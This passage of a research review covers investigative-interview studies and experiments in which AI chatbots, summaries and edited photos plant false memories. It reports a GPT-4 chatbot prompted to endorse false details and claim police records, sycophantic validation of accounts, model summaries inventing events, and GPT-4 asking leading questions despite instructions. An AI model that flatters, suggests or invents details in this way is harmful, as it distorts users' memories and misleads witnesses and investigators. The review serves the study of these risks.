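Interviewers can learn these rules fairly easily, but keeping to them is much harder. *Is Ongoing Feedback Necessary to Maintain The Quality of Investigative Interviews* (Lamb, Sternberg and colleagues, 2002) describes two programmes in which interviewers spent a week or more learning what to ask and why. Afterwards they could explain good practice but questioned children exactly as they had before.

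*The Effects of Intensive Training and Ongoing Supervision* (2002), by the same researchers, compared four kinds of training. It covered 21 experienced interviewers and 96 of their interviews, each matched with one from before the training. One group learned only the principles, and a second also practised a script for the opening phases. The other two groups used the full protocol and met every month to review real interviews, and one of them also received individual comments on every interview. Only these last two groups clearly improved, and the individual comments made no further measurable difference.

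The 2002 feedback study shows what happened when such help stopped. For about a year, eight American police officers received written comments on every interview and attended regular group sessions. The researchers compared 37 interviews from that year with 37 similar ones from the following six months.

| | During feedback | After it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations, as a share of questions and prompts | 34% | 20% |
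| Option-posing questions | 24% | 33% |
| Suggestive questions | 7% | 11% |
| Share of details that came from invitations | 50% | 28% |
| Relevant details per interview | 211 | 137 |

Each invitation still elicited about as many details as before, so the officers gave up a method that was working. Eight officers is a small sample, but all five who contributed several interviews to both periods changed in the same direction.

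A recent national study shows how far interviewers can depart from their training. Johnson, Grung and colleagues (2025), in *Children's Elaboration of Forensically Relevant Information in Response to Invitations*, analysed 256 Norwegian police interviews from 2015 to 2017 with alleged abuse victims aged two to six. All the interviewers had trained in Norway's own model, which also puts open questions first. Yet only 2.7% of their 39,483 questions and prompts about the suspected abuse were invitations. In 224 of the interviews, the interviewer never asked a general question such as "Tell me what happened." In the other 32, it came on average at about the 123rd exchange, after many narrower questions.

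The children could answer open questions. They gave relevant information in response to 70% of general invitations and 83% of cued ones, though that difference could be due to chance. They did better when the invitation came earlier. When an interviewer followed one cued invitation with another, the child added something relevant in 31 of 33 cases. After an option-posing question, the child did so only 26% of the time. Interviewers may have saved their second invitations for talkative children, which would exaggerate the gap. The researchers also could not check whether the answers were true.

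Trained interviewers may stop asking open questions, even though these work, because they doubt that the answers will include the specific facts they need to support a charge, such as names and times. Practitioners said this in interviews that Johnson and colleagues cite. Ground rules may be easier to keep up. In 241 American interviews summarised by CALiO, an online child-abuse library, highly trained interviewers routinely presented and practised them. Interviewers can recite a ground rule from a page, but they have to choose each later question while thinking about what the child has just said.

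A developer therefore can't assume that an assistant that can explain the rules will follow them when it questions people, even though Sun and colleagues expected a language model to follow them better than untrained people do. The NICHD researchers found this gap between explaining the rules and following them by coding transcripts question by question, and they had to keep coding them after training ended.

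### From children to adults

Like the figures from the daycare experiments, the percentages in these studies come from children and don't carry over directly to adults. Some of the protocol's techniques also address limits that adults don't have, such as a poor grasp of time.

However, the difference between children and adults shrinks as children get older. According to a University of Washington interviewing guide, suggestibility is no greater a concern with typical teenagers than with adults. Open questions are preferred mainly because people have to search their memories to answer them, which is true at any age. Trials of the cognitive interview, mostly with adults, also support letting the witness talk freely first.

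The ground rules probably also apply when an assistant helps an adult remember. Adults know they may say "I don't know", but participants in the summer-camp experiment still made up an answer when the interviewer insisted. Adults may also hesitate to correct an assistant that sounds well informed. It would seem absurd to them to practise by correcting a deliberate mistake about their age, and no study here shows whether a plain reminder would work as well.

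The practice narrative and the long rapport phase are less suited to AI assistants. Tamm and colleagues cite practitioners who warned that an elaborate rapport phase could make even adolescents less responsive. Someone looking for a scarf probably won't want to describe a birthday party first as practice, although she may not realise how much detail would help.

The transition phase is the hardest part of the protocol to justify in a chat. An investigator who suspects abuse has a duty to find out about it, and may have a medical report or another witness's statement to justify a more specific question. A user normally brings up the subject herself, and an assistant usually has only her own words as evidence of anything she hasn't mentioned. Someone who has chosen to ask for help remembering is also less likely to be reluctant. She may be too willing to supply an answer, and the studies of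 silent children offer little guidance on how to help her.

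## Experiments on AI text that changes what people remember

In the research described so far, a person asked the questions or wrote the misleading text. Since 2024, psychologists and computer scientists have repeated some of the classic suggestion experiments with a language model in that role. Their results are the most direct evidence yet about assistants. In most of these experiments, though, the researchers chose the false details and either wrote them into the text or told the model to supply them.

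### A chatbot instructed to agree

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, including Elizabeth Loftus, tested whether a chatbot that reacts to people's answers misleads them more than a form with the same questions (*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, 2024). The 200 participants watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera recording of an armed robbery in a shop, then played Pac-Man for the same length of time. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of 50.

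The control group got no questions at this stage. The second group filled in a form with 25 yes/no questions, five of which presupposed something false. One asked about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. The third group got the same 25 questions from a scripted chatbot that moved on after each answer. The fourth group got them from a chatbot running on GPT-4, which also commented on the answers. The researchers told both chatbot groups that they were talking to an AI police chatbot.

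After another short break, everyone answered 25 follow-up questions on a scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". One question was whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo, though none of the robbers had one. For questions about the five false details, the researchers counted any answer on the "yes" side as a false memory. They repeated the questions a week later.

| Group | False memories on the same day | A week later |
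|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These percentages are shares of the five details, not of the participants. On the first day, participants who talked to the chatbot that commented accepted an average of 1.8 of the five, compared with 0.5 in the control group.

The form and the scripted chatbot did not differ reliably, so putting the questions in a chat window made little difference by itself. The misleading questions had a larger effect than the comments. The rate of false memories was 16 points higher in the scripted chatbot's group than in the control group, and the comments added a little under 10 points more.

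A week later, the gap between the control group and the group that got comments had shrunk from 25.6 points to 16.4 because the control group had got worse, not because the misled people had recovered. The test itself may have caused this decline. The control group first read about a tattooed robber in the follow-up questions, and a week later some may have remembered the tattoo but not where it came from.

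The researchers' prompt for these comments told GPT-4 to treat an answer as consistent with the evidence if it was correct or if it accepted the false detail. A participant who said yes to the question about the camera was told that the answer was correct and that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle. The chatbot also wrote, "Your attention to this detail is commendable." It gave confirming feedback, as the interviewer did in the summer-camp experiment, and added new details about a car that never existed.

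The prompt also had GPT-4 contradict people who resisted. One participant wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have" but that a tattoo might have been hard to notice, and the participant later reported having seen one. For some answers, the chatbot could also say that most people had answered differently, much as the Wee Care investigators told children that others had already talked. The experiment can't show how much each technique contributed.

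Chan and colleagues therefore measured the effects of a chatbot that asks misleading questions and is instructed to endorse the wrong answers. They did not measure how often an assistant would do either without instructions. The police chatbot also claimed to have records of the robbery, whereas the woman with the scarf knows her assistant has no record of the dinner unless she gave it one.

The paper reports that confidence in false memories was about twice as high after the chatbot's comments as in the control group. Part of that difference probably comes from how the researchers calculated it. Confidence in each false memory was scored from 1 to 3, but the control group's average was below 0.5, so the absence of a false memory must have counted as zero. A group with more false memories would then get a higher score even if its members were no surer of them. Confidence in true memories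 was about the same in all four groups.

### False details in a conversation

In that experiment the chatbot asked the questions. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) instead tested ordinary discussion with a chatbot that deliberately worked false information into the conversation. The 180 participants first read an article. Two groups then read a summary of it, one honest and one misleading, and two others discussed it with an honest or a misleading chatbot. A fifth group did neither. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more.

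A blog post also titled *Slip through the chat* says the articles covered a shoplifting case in Britain, the funding of drug development, and Thai politics after the 2023 election. It reports that people who had the misleading chat formed false memories at 2.92 times the rate of people who only read the original. According to Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it*, Pataranutaporn told a reporter that people who got misleading summaries or chats also retained less of the true information and were less confident about what they did retain. A misleading assistant can therefore lead people to leave out true details as well as add false ones.

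A conversation might mislead people more than a summary for several reasons. The chatbot gives the false detail in reply to something the person has just said, so they are likely to pay attention to it and may repeat it in their next message. The detail may also appear more often in a conversation than in a summary. An assistant that helps someone remember works through conversation, so it would be useful to know which of these reasons matters most.

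However, the participants were remembering an article, not something they had lived through. They had to tell apart two texts on the same subject, and similar sources are easy to confuse, as in Lindsay's experiments. Someone trying to separate their memory of a chat from their memory of an actual evening has more clues to use, at least while the evening is recent.

### Altered photographs

Assistants can now also sharpen, edit or animate a user's old photographs. In *Synthetic human memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) showed 200 people 24 images, some like those on news sites and others personal, such as wedding photographs. Participants had two minutes to swipe through the images, then played Pac-Man for two minutes. They then saw either the same images again, AI-edited versions, AI-generated videos, or videos made from the edited versions, before answering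 24 questions about the original images.

The edited versions led to more false recollections than the originals, and the videos of edited images led to up to twice as many, according to the MIT Media Lab, where the team works. People were also more confident in these false memories. According to *Synthetic Human Memories*, the second set was labelled "AI-enhanced image", but participants didn't know what had changed. Errors rose despite the label, but the experiment had no unlabelled version for comparison, so it's unclear whether the label helped.

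An edited photograph can show details that a question can't, such as the expression on someone's face, and people tend to treat photographs as evidence. A user who asks an assistant to restore a blurred picture of her grandmother could later remember a smile that the software added.

Text can also create false memories without a picture. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *研究发现：AI可篡改人类记忆，植入从未发生的虚假事件* (2026), summarises a Washington Post survey of this research, including an experiment in which nearly half the participants remembered film remakes that don't exist, such as *The Matrix* with Will Smith. It also reports that fake videos are not consistently better than text alone at creating false memories.

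### A wrong sign in a summary

*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, September 2026) reports a new version of the 1978 stop-sign experiment. Participants watched a short animation in which a red car approached a junction with either a stop sign or a yield sign, turned, and hit a pedestrian. One to two days later, they read a summary of the animation, written with ChatGPT, that named either the right sign or the wrong one. They then took a test of 12 two-choice questions.

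Among the 328 people in the analysis, 83.6% of those whose summary named the right sign chose it in the test, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the wrong one. The gap was slightly narrower in the 1978 study. Adrien (2026), in *ChatGPT peut modifier vos souvenirs*, notes that the researchers had told people to answer from their memory of the video, not the summary. People remembered most of the scene, and 96.6% correctly recalled whether it took place by day or at night, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026).

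The researchers, not ChatGPT, introduced the wrong sign. SmarterArticles explains that they removed sentences from the summaries and inserted passages from other AI-generated summaries, so that people who had seen a stop sign read about a yield sign, and vice versa. Like the other experiments, this one shows how people respond to a plausible error once it is in the text.

The two groups differed by 39 percentage points. If each person either went by the summary or would have given the same answer regardless, about 39% went by the summary. Some of them benefited, because the summary correctly described a sign they had forgotten or missed. McCloskey and Zaragoza's objection to the original experiment also applies here, since a person who never noticed the sign loses no memory by trusting the text. This may not matter much in practice, because a user who never noticed how her friend got home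 will still mislead anyone who relies on her if she repeats an assistant's mistaken summary.

The timing probably strengthened the effect. In the 1978 experiments, SmarterArticles reports, misleading information did more harm when given just before the test than right after the event. People who ask an assistant about last Saturday are in the more vulnerable position, because their memory has had days to fade and they may act on the summary as soon as they read it.

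### Whether an "AI" label helps

Sim, Eiger and Kohno told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a human transcriber had, although ChatGPT wrote them all. The "AI" label did not significantly protect participants against the wrong sign. Trust in AI and familiarity with it made no difference either, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). In the robbery experiment, too, people who considered the AI trustworthy were not reliably more likely to form false memories.

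Warnings that a text contained errors reduced false reports in earlier experiments, but a label that only names the writer gives no such warning. Still, the result suggests that knowing an AI wrote a summary, as an assistant's users always do, isn't enough to make them discount it.

This is a problem for organisations that rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. An officer who checks an AI-written arrest report compares it with his memory of the arrest, and reading the report may change that memory. Similarly, when an assistant ends a summary with "Does that sound right?", the woman may check the taxi against a mental image she formed while reading the summary.

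### Errors in model-written summaries

The experiments above mostly measure how readily people adopt a false detail, not how often an assistant introduces one. Sim, Eiger and Kohno also examined what models write when nobody has planted an error.

They gave two versions of the animation, which lasts 25 seconds, to ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each model summarised each version five times. The prompt asked for a neutral, factual summary of at least 300 words, with no speculation and no invented facts. SmarterArticles gives the results for the 20 summaries:

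- Every summary contained mistakes, between 7 and 21 each.
- On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details, and 19 of the 20 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian.
- 65% got something critical wrong, and 90% got something less important wrong.
- 60% added things that were not in the video, such as extra vehicles and pedestrians.

According to one summary, the pedestrian never entered the road. Eiger told Neuroscience News that it was striking "how bad the summaries were, even at this stage in AI development".

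Twenty summaries of nearly identical clips, all written from one prompt, can't give a general error rate, and both companies have since released newer models. The 300-word requirement may also have encouraged padding, since very little happens in 25 seconds. An assistant that helps someone remember usually has an easier task, because it summarises what the person has typed rather than interpreting video.

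Of the three kinds of failure, the added material is the closest to an introduced detail. The models invented things, such as a second car, even though the prompt told them not to. The memory experiment tested only a swapped sign, so it doesn't show whether people would forget the collision after reading that no one entered the road. They might well reject the whole summary as absurd, in which case a small, believable mistake would do more harm.

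### Two checks that worked

Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, tested two ways of limiting this harm. Their 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated police report about it. The report was either accurate or contained misinformation. The misinformation made people's memories of the incident less accurate and affected how they perceived it, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

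The two safeguards, having people actively look for errors and showing them footage from a body-worn camera, were both largely effective. The label in the road-sign experiment identified only who wrote the text. Someone looking for errors has to compare each claim with what she remembers before she accepts it. This may explain why looking for errors worked better than the label, though no single experiment has compared the two.

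Looking for errors can help only if the reader still has a memory to compare the text with. Spearing and colleagues' participants had read a clear account the day before. A user asking about an evening three weeks ago may remember nothing that contradicts the detail about the taxi. Checking the text against footage avoids this problem, but few people have footage of an evening like that. A receipt or a text message sent on the way home can be used to check a single detail.

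### Forgetting who had the idea

A user who later doubts the taxi may wonder whether she or the assistant brought it up. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested how well people can answer such questions. They gave 184 participants problems such as plastic waste in the ocean. For each problem, participants came up with five ideas of one to three words, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. They then wrote a sentence about each idea, again alone or with the chatbot.

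A week later, the researchers showed participants 40 of their sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen, and asked where each idea and each sentence had come from. Participants did best on items they had produced alone. Compared with these items, the odds of correctly naming the source of an idea were 95% lower when the idea came from the chatbot and the participant wrote the sentence, and 86% lower when the participant had the idea and the chatbot helped with the sentence. When the chatbot helped with both, participants did better than you would expect from these figures, but still worse than when they worked alone.

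A 95% fall in odds can mean a much smaller fall in the share of correct answers. Suppose people correctly identify the source of 95% of the ideas they thought of and wrote up alone, which is odds of 19 to 1. Odds that are 95% lower are about 1 to 1, so people would be right about half the time when the chatbot supplied the idea and they wrote the sentence themselves. With odds 86% lower, they would be right about 73% of the time.

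Ideas were hardest to attribute in the mixed cases, where both the person and the AI had contributed, and most conversations about the past are mixed. The woman says she left at eleven, the assistant suggests a taxi, and she replies that the back seat was cold. A week later, she may take that detail as proof that she remembered the taxi herself. Zindulka and colleagues draw on source monitoring to explain such errors, arguing that when a chatbot phrases an idea fluently and fits it to the conversation, few features mark the idea as someone else's.

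Participants also overestimated how well they had done, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences, which is another reason for an assistant to check the transcript before asking the user who first mentioned the taxi. The experiment tested invented ideas rather than memories, and participants had no reason to care who thought of each one. People may keep better track of claims about their own lives than of ideas about plastic waste.

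### Sycophancy without a script

Brandon May and Becky Milne, who study investigative interviewing, may have the most relevant result, but they have published very little about it. In a 2026 article for The Conversation about AI in police interviews, they write that their "ongoing research" has found significantly lower recall accuracy, and more recall errors, among people exposed to sycophantic systems that validate and elaborate on their accounts. They give no sample size, procedure or figures, so for now this is a statement by two experts and is weaker evidence than a published experiment.

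If the data support it, the finding would fill a gap in the work of Chan and colleagues, whose chatbot started from misleading questions that a person had written. In the situation Milne and May describe, the witness supplies the account and the system only praises it and builds on it. This is closer to how an ordinary assistant might respond to "maybe the back seat of the taxi?"

Other researchers have tested how readily chatbots accept false claims, though not claims about a user's life. In an experiment at the Rochester Institute of Technology, researchers nudged several chatbots towards false details about films, for example by asking about a scene with a Hitler reference. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* reports that Claude was the most resistant, ChatGPT and Grok were moderately resistant, and Gemini and DeepSeek accepted and repeated the falsehoods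 nearly half the time. A second nudge increased agreement with the Hitler claim by 28%. Chatbots are trained on text about most films but not about the woman's Saturday evening, so they may be even less likely to object to her claim.

Shen and LC (2026) came closer to ordinary use. They had people watch a short robbery video and write a statement about it with help from either a standard GPT or one that followed an eyewitness protocol. Among people who used the standard version, those who believed they had understood the event clearly were more likely to trust what it wrote. Feeling sure of their memory may make people less careful with the assistant's version of it.

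### The user's own past

Nearly all these experiments test memory for a video, a set of pictures or a text that the researchers supplied, so that they can check answers against a record. Hardly any research has tested how AI systems affect people's memories of their own lives. The shopping-mall studies and others like them concerned people's own childhoods, but the suggestion did not come from a chatbot.

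The effects could be weaker for a user's own past. Participants had no particular reason to notice which sign stood at the junction, but someone recalling an argument with her sister cares a great deal about who said what. She was also there, can approach the memory from several directions, and can ask her sister. But the effects could also be stronger, because the argument may be ten years old, while the chatbot began its questions minutes after participants watched the robbery video. An assistant that knows her family and habits can also make guesses that fit her life much better than a false tattoo fits a robbery.

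The experiments were short as well. The police chatbot's interview took 10 to 20 minutes, and no participant used it daily. A better test would have people record some ordinary days, wait a few weeks, and then talk about those days with an assistant not instructed to mislead them. Researchers could then count both the true details the conversation brought back and the false ones it added, since chatbots that follow good interviewing practice have also improved recall.

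## Tests of AI systems as interviewers

Researchers designed most of the chatbots in those experiments to mislead people. Other researchers have built chatbots to interview people well and compared them with questionnaires, trained professionals or no interview at all. The results matter to police, who often can't question witnesses soon after a crime. The UK launched its first AI centre for policing in June 2026. *Investigative interviews are key to solving crimes* suggests that chatbots could conduct first interviews with witnesses or prompt officers with open questions during an interview.

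Some tests measure how many details people recall correctly and incorrectly. Others only classify the questions a system asks, which is easier but doesn't show how those questions affected anyone's memory.

### Chatbots with a fixed script

*Protecting victim and witness statement* (Minhas, Elphick and Shaw, 2021) tested a chatbot that used two techniques from the cognitive interview, context reinstatement and the instruction to report everything. The 127 participants watched a video of under two minutes in which a man hints that he will help a colleague get promoted if she goes on a date with him. They then typed what they remembered, as though it had happened to them, into one of four tools that looked the same on screen.

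The free-recall tool asked a single open question. The questionnaire added a list of follow-up questions, which participants could see all at once, and a basic chatbot asked the same follow-ups one at a time. The AI chatbot instead asked about key words from what the person had typed, for example "You referred to Mike. Please tell me more about Mike."

That is a cued invitation. The chatbot made its follow-ups by putting the person's own word into a ready-made sentence, without using a large language model. It might pick an unhelpful word, but it would not ask about a taxi unless the person had mentioned one.

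| Tool | Correct details | Extra descriptive details | Incorrect details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 14.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Questionnaire | 16.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Basic chatbot | 15.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| AI chatbot | 17.9 | 4.1 | 1.5 |

People gave reliably more correct details overall with the AI chatbot than with free recall. They also gave slightly more than with the other two tools, but that difference could be due to chance. The chatbot had a clearer advantage over all three methods for extra descriptive details, such as what a person looked like. The paper says the chatbot drew the fewest incorrect details, but free recall drew slightly fewer.

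By these averages, accuracy was about 92% for both free recall and the AI chatbot, 89% for the basic chatbot and 87% for the questionnaire. Asking people about things they had already mentioned therefore seems to have brought out more information without making their accounts less accurate. The questionnaire's general follow-up questions brought out more errors as well as more information.

All Turtles funded this research on behalf of Spot, a chatbot based partly on the results, and one of the three researchers co-created Spot. The researchers disclosed this and registered their plans in advance, but people with no stake in the product still need to repeat the study. The researchers also excluded 33 people who had misunderstood the task or answered the first question with only one sentence. Many people who ask an assistant for help will write only one sentence, so the results may not apply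 to them.

In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) tested whether a short early conversation with a chatbot helps people remember more later. Ninety adults watched a one-minute video of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, a third of them answered an interviewer's brief questions in person, a third answered similar questions from a chatbot called ChatCharlie, and a third did neither. ChatCharlie followed College of Policing guidance for officers at crime scenes. It gave ground rules and then asked a mix of open and closed questions. A week later, one interviewer questioned everyone in person.

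| Early account | Correct details a week later | Errors | Confabulations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatCharlie | 56.7 | 6.6 | 0.9 | 89% |
| In person | 52.5 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 90% |
| None | 38.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 85% |

People who had used the chatbot recalled 48% more correct details than those who had given no early account. They also recalled more than the people interviewed in person, but that difference was not statistically significant.

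The paper is inconsistent about confabulations. According to the text, both groups with an early account confabulated less than the group without one, but the paper's table, the source of the figures above, shows that they confabulated more. The paper's other results fit the table better. The accuracy percentages roughly match the table's counts, and the paper separately reports that the in-person group confabulated more than the chatbot group when answering the later interview's follow-up questions. If the table is right, using the chatbot made little difference to confabulations, which averaged less than one per person with or without it.

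Much of the benefit probably came from recalling the event early, as with the Self-Administered Interview. Someone who wrote down what they remembered in a notebook might have gained almost as much, but the experiment had no such group. It also gives little evidence about cases like the woman with the scarf, who asks for help days after the dinner. It suggests that someone who has just had an important conversation should record their own account straight away, and that a simple chatbot can help them do it.

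The chatbot also seemed less likely to make people overconfident. Right after the early account, people interviewed in person rated their confidence in what they had recalled at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 2.8 in the chatbot group. The two groups had recalled about the same amount. A week later, confidence had fallen sharply in the in-person group and hardly changed in the chatbot group. Confidence did not predict accuracy at either point. Dando and Adam suggest that the human interviewer's rapport-building may have raised confidence at first. ChatCharlie's interviews included no rapport-building. Many current assistants are warm and encouraging, so they may not share this advantage.

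### Language models that write the questions

An interview script written for robberies is little help to someone looking for a lost scarf. A language model can ask about any event and adapt to each answer, but its developers cannot know in advance what it will ask, as they can with a script.

In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, children aged six to eight watched a short video of a man and a child playing and taking photographs. ChatGPT-3.5 then interviewed 40 of them over a video call. A researcher read the model's questions aloud and typed in the children's answers. Untrained university students interviewed the other 38. The model and the students received almost the same instructions, including to always try to ask open questions.

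Both the model and the students asked mostly option-posing questions, which made up 63% of the model's questions and 58% of the students'. Only one of the model's 435 questions was fully open, compared with 27 of the students' 872. About 29% of the model's questions and 27% of the students' were of a recommended type, either open or directive, so the researchers were wrong to expect the model to follow the guidance better.

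The children nevertheless told both interviewers about the same number of different correct details, on average 8.5 with the model and 7.5 with the students. They gave about two false details with the model and three with the students. The model asked about 11 questions and the students asked 23, so the model got almost twice as many new correct details per question.

Part of this efficiency probably comes from stopping early. A child's first answers usually contain the most new information, so an interviewer who stops early tends to get more new information per question. The model often stopped soon after a child had described part of the video, and children in both groups reported only about a tenth of the details the researchers had listed. The pause before the model's questions was also longer, almost nine seconds compared with three and a half, because someone had to type in each answer.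 Sun and colleagues think this pause may have helped the children remember.

Recommended questions drew more correct details than the others, as expected, but also more incorrect ones. Based on the averages in the paper, accuracy was nearly the same, with roughly 90% of details correct for recommended questions and 89% for the rest. The children had just watched a harmless video and were eager to talk about it, so they had little reason to guess.

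A later study, *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026), tested friendly conversation separately from questions about the event. In its first experiment, either a language model or a person wrote the rapport-building questions, and all the children then answered the same memory questions. When the model had written the rapport questions, the children talked more, gave more detailed answers, and later recalled the event more accurately. They liked both interviewers about equally.

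In the second experiment, the rapport phase was the same for everyone and the interviewers wrote the memory questions. The model asked fewer questions than trained human interviewers, and fewer of the recommended open ones. Each of its questions brought out more correct details, but also more errors about central parts of the event. Whether a person or an avatar presented the questions made no significant difference in either experiment.

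A child's errors about central facts, such as what a suspect did, are more serious than errors about details such as the colour of a chair, because they are more likely to harm an investigation. HEUNI's *Academic article on AI and child witness interviewing* (2026), a summary from a crime-prevention institute affiliated with the United Nations, concludes that AI models should support trained interviewers, not replace them.

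The two experiments also suggest that models do well at the part of an interview that isn't about the event, such as asking a child about her hobbies. This takes interest and fluency, and a clumsy question does not damage her memory of the event. Questions about the event itself need much more careful wording. A user may therefore enjoy talking to an assistant, and even remember more as a result, while it asks poor questions about what happened.

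### From single questions to whole conversations

Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*, tested models on single questions and on whole conversations. The single-question test used 100 short excerpts from interviews with children in suspected abuse cases. Each excerpt ended with something the child had said, and the task was to write the next question. Sixty people with a background in psychology, sixty without one, GPT-4 and the open model Llama 2 took part.

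GPT-4 wrote invitations 67.8% of the time and option-posing questions 3.7% of the time. For the psychologists, the figures were 5.4% and 31.4%.

The psychologists were at a disadvantage because they had no special training in investigative interviewing and couldn't look back at the instructions. When GPT-4 received the same instructions, only 10.2% of its questions were invitations and 33.4% were option-posing. The share of invitations rose to 67.8% after the researchers gave it a second prompt with less explanation and more direct examples of good and bad questions. The psychologists never saw this second prompt, so the experiment shows that GPT-4 could write good questions when well instructed, but not that it was twelve times better than psychologists.

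The researchers also left suggestive questions out of this analysis, because recognising one often requires more context than a single question provides. An interviewer could therefore have a high share of invitations and still introduce many details.

For the second task, GPT-4 conducted 16 interviews in Japanese with simulated children. Each avatar was programmed with nine true details. The avatars often avoided the subject, as real children do, and could give false details in reply to poor questions. The researchers compared GPT-4 with 32 professionals (clinical psychologists and police officers) and 32 students from earlier studies, half of whom had practised with the avatars and received feedback on their questions. The table gives averages per interview, with the share of recommended questions calculated from the first two columns.

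| Interviewer | Recommended questions | Non-recommended questions | Share recommended | Correct details | Wrong details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.69 | 17.69 | 33% | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| Students, no feedback | 8.13 | 8.75 | 48% | 2.38 | 2.63 |
| Students, after feedback | 9.81 | 5.94 | 62% | 2.19 | 1.06 |
| Professionals, no feedback | 12.25 | 14.50 | 46% | 3.06 | 2.31 |
| Professionals, after feedback | 18.75 | 6.81 | 73% | 5.38 | 0.94 |

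Only a third of GPT-4's questions were of a recommended type, compared with almost three quarters for professionals who had received feedback. Professionals without feedback did much worse than those with it, and did not differ reliably from GPT-4 on either recommended or non-recommended questions. Non-recommended questions here include repetitive, overlong and confusing ones as well as option-posing and suggestive ones, so GPT-4's figure of 17.69 per interview is not a count of leading questions.

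GPT-4 also drew very few false details, but most of its interviews hardly touched on the suspected abuse, so the avatars had little to get wrong. It drew the fewest true details too, yet it would rank first in the table if the interviewers were judged only by false details.

GPT-4 may have done so much worse in conversation partly because, in the excerpts, a human interviewer had already brought the child to the subject. One excerpt ends with the child mentioning "that one time with John", and the obvious next step is to ask the child to tell more about that time. In a live interview, each question also affects the next answer, so one poor choice can lead to several more. When GPT-4 asked an avatar about nearly collapsing during a game, the avatar said that she loved anime. GPT-4 asked which anime she had been watching, and they were soon discussing the penguins in *Madagascar*.

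Järvilehto and colleagues suggest that this comes from how developers train language models. An assistant learns to respond helpfully to the latest message, but an interviewer has to remember the conversation's purpose and return to it. When an avatar said "I don't know", GPT-4 tended to reassure it and then change the subject or stop. It also sometimes asked two or three questions at once, despite an instruction to ask only one. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it fits the transcripts.

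GPT-4's prompt for the live interviews prohibited leading questions. Even so, one of its messages to an avatar included questions about whether the teacher ever touched the child during football and whether there was touching at other times. Before each interview, GPT-4 had received a summary of why adults were worried. The Wee Care investigators also knew what the suspicion was before they began their interviews.

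The two tasks differed in other ways, so the weaker results in the live interviews can't be attributed to conversation alone. One task was in English and the other in Japanese, and only the live task included professionals who had practised and received feedback. The prompts also differed, and GPT-4's high score on the excerpts depended on one that the researchers did not use in the live interviews. A better test would give the same model the same instructions in both tasks.

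Another reason to test whole conversations is that a small risk per question adds up. In GPT-4's best result on the excerpts, 3.7% of its questions were option-posing. If every question carried that same risk, a conversation of twenty questions would have about a 53% chance of including at least one option-posing question. The risk of introducing details adds up in the same way, and one question about a taxi may be enough to give the woman a false memory, even if the other nineteen are perfect.

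Some of GPT-4's faults matter less when an assistant is helping an adult. An investigator has to return to a suspicion that a child avoids, but an adult user is entitled to change the subject, and an assistant that keeps returning her to a painful one may harm her. Asking several questions at once or offering answers to choose from would still be a problem.

### Newer models

ChatGPT-3.5, Llama 2 and the version of GPT-4 in these tests date from 2022 and 2023, and their developers have since replaced them with far more capable models. Newer models generally follow instructions better, so the percentages above don't estimate how a current assistant would behave. The results for the scripted chatbots are less outdated because the scripted questions don't depend on a model's abilities.

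The closest test of a 2026 model covers research interviews, not memory. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI interviewers from earlier research, all running on GPT-5.4 mini. They interviewed 450 people for up to half an hour each about managing their weight, Asian American identity and politics, or using generative AI at work. The researchers scored whole transcripts, counting questions that were unclear and remarks that suggested an answer or contained an assumption. Some of the researchers work for Listen Labs, a company that runs AI-led interviews and recruited the participants.

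The researchers read the interviews that participants had rated worst and found that the most common failure was repetition. Some systems, especially InterviewGPT, kept repeating a question when the answer was not full enough. One person replied, "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question", and added that the answer was still no. An adult talking about her opinions can get annoyed and stick to her answer, but someone unsure of a memory may take the repetition as a sign that her first answer was wrong.

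All five interviewers used the same model, so the differences between them came from the instructions and software around it. LLMRoleplay, which gathered the most relevant material, referred to something the person had said and asked for an example. A developer can therefore change how an assistant asks questions without waiting for a better model.

Ivey and colleagues also tested the same interviewers on simulated participants, after setting their memories and traits such as talkativeness and willingness to share. Scores from the simulated interviews closely matched those from the real ones, with an average correlation of 0.86 across 12 measures, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was lower, at 0.60, for how comfortable people felt. Simulated participants tended to say when they didn't want to discuss something, while real people more often kept quiet, then reported the question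 or left a note in the survey afterwards. An assistant therefore can't assume that a user who keeps answering is happy to continue.

The participants in this study had no film to remember, so it can't show whether GPT-5.4 mini helped people recall things accurately or added false details. According to the paper, some styles of interview also use leading questions on purpose, for example to challenge someone's opinion. In an interview about memory, such a question could change the person's answer.

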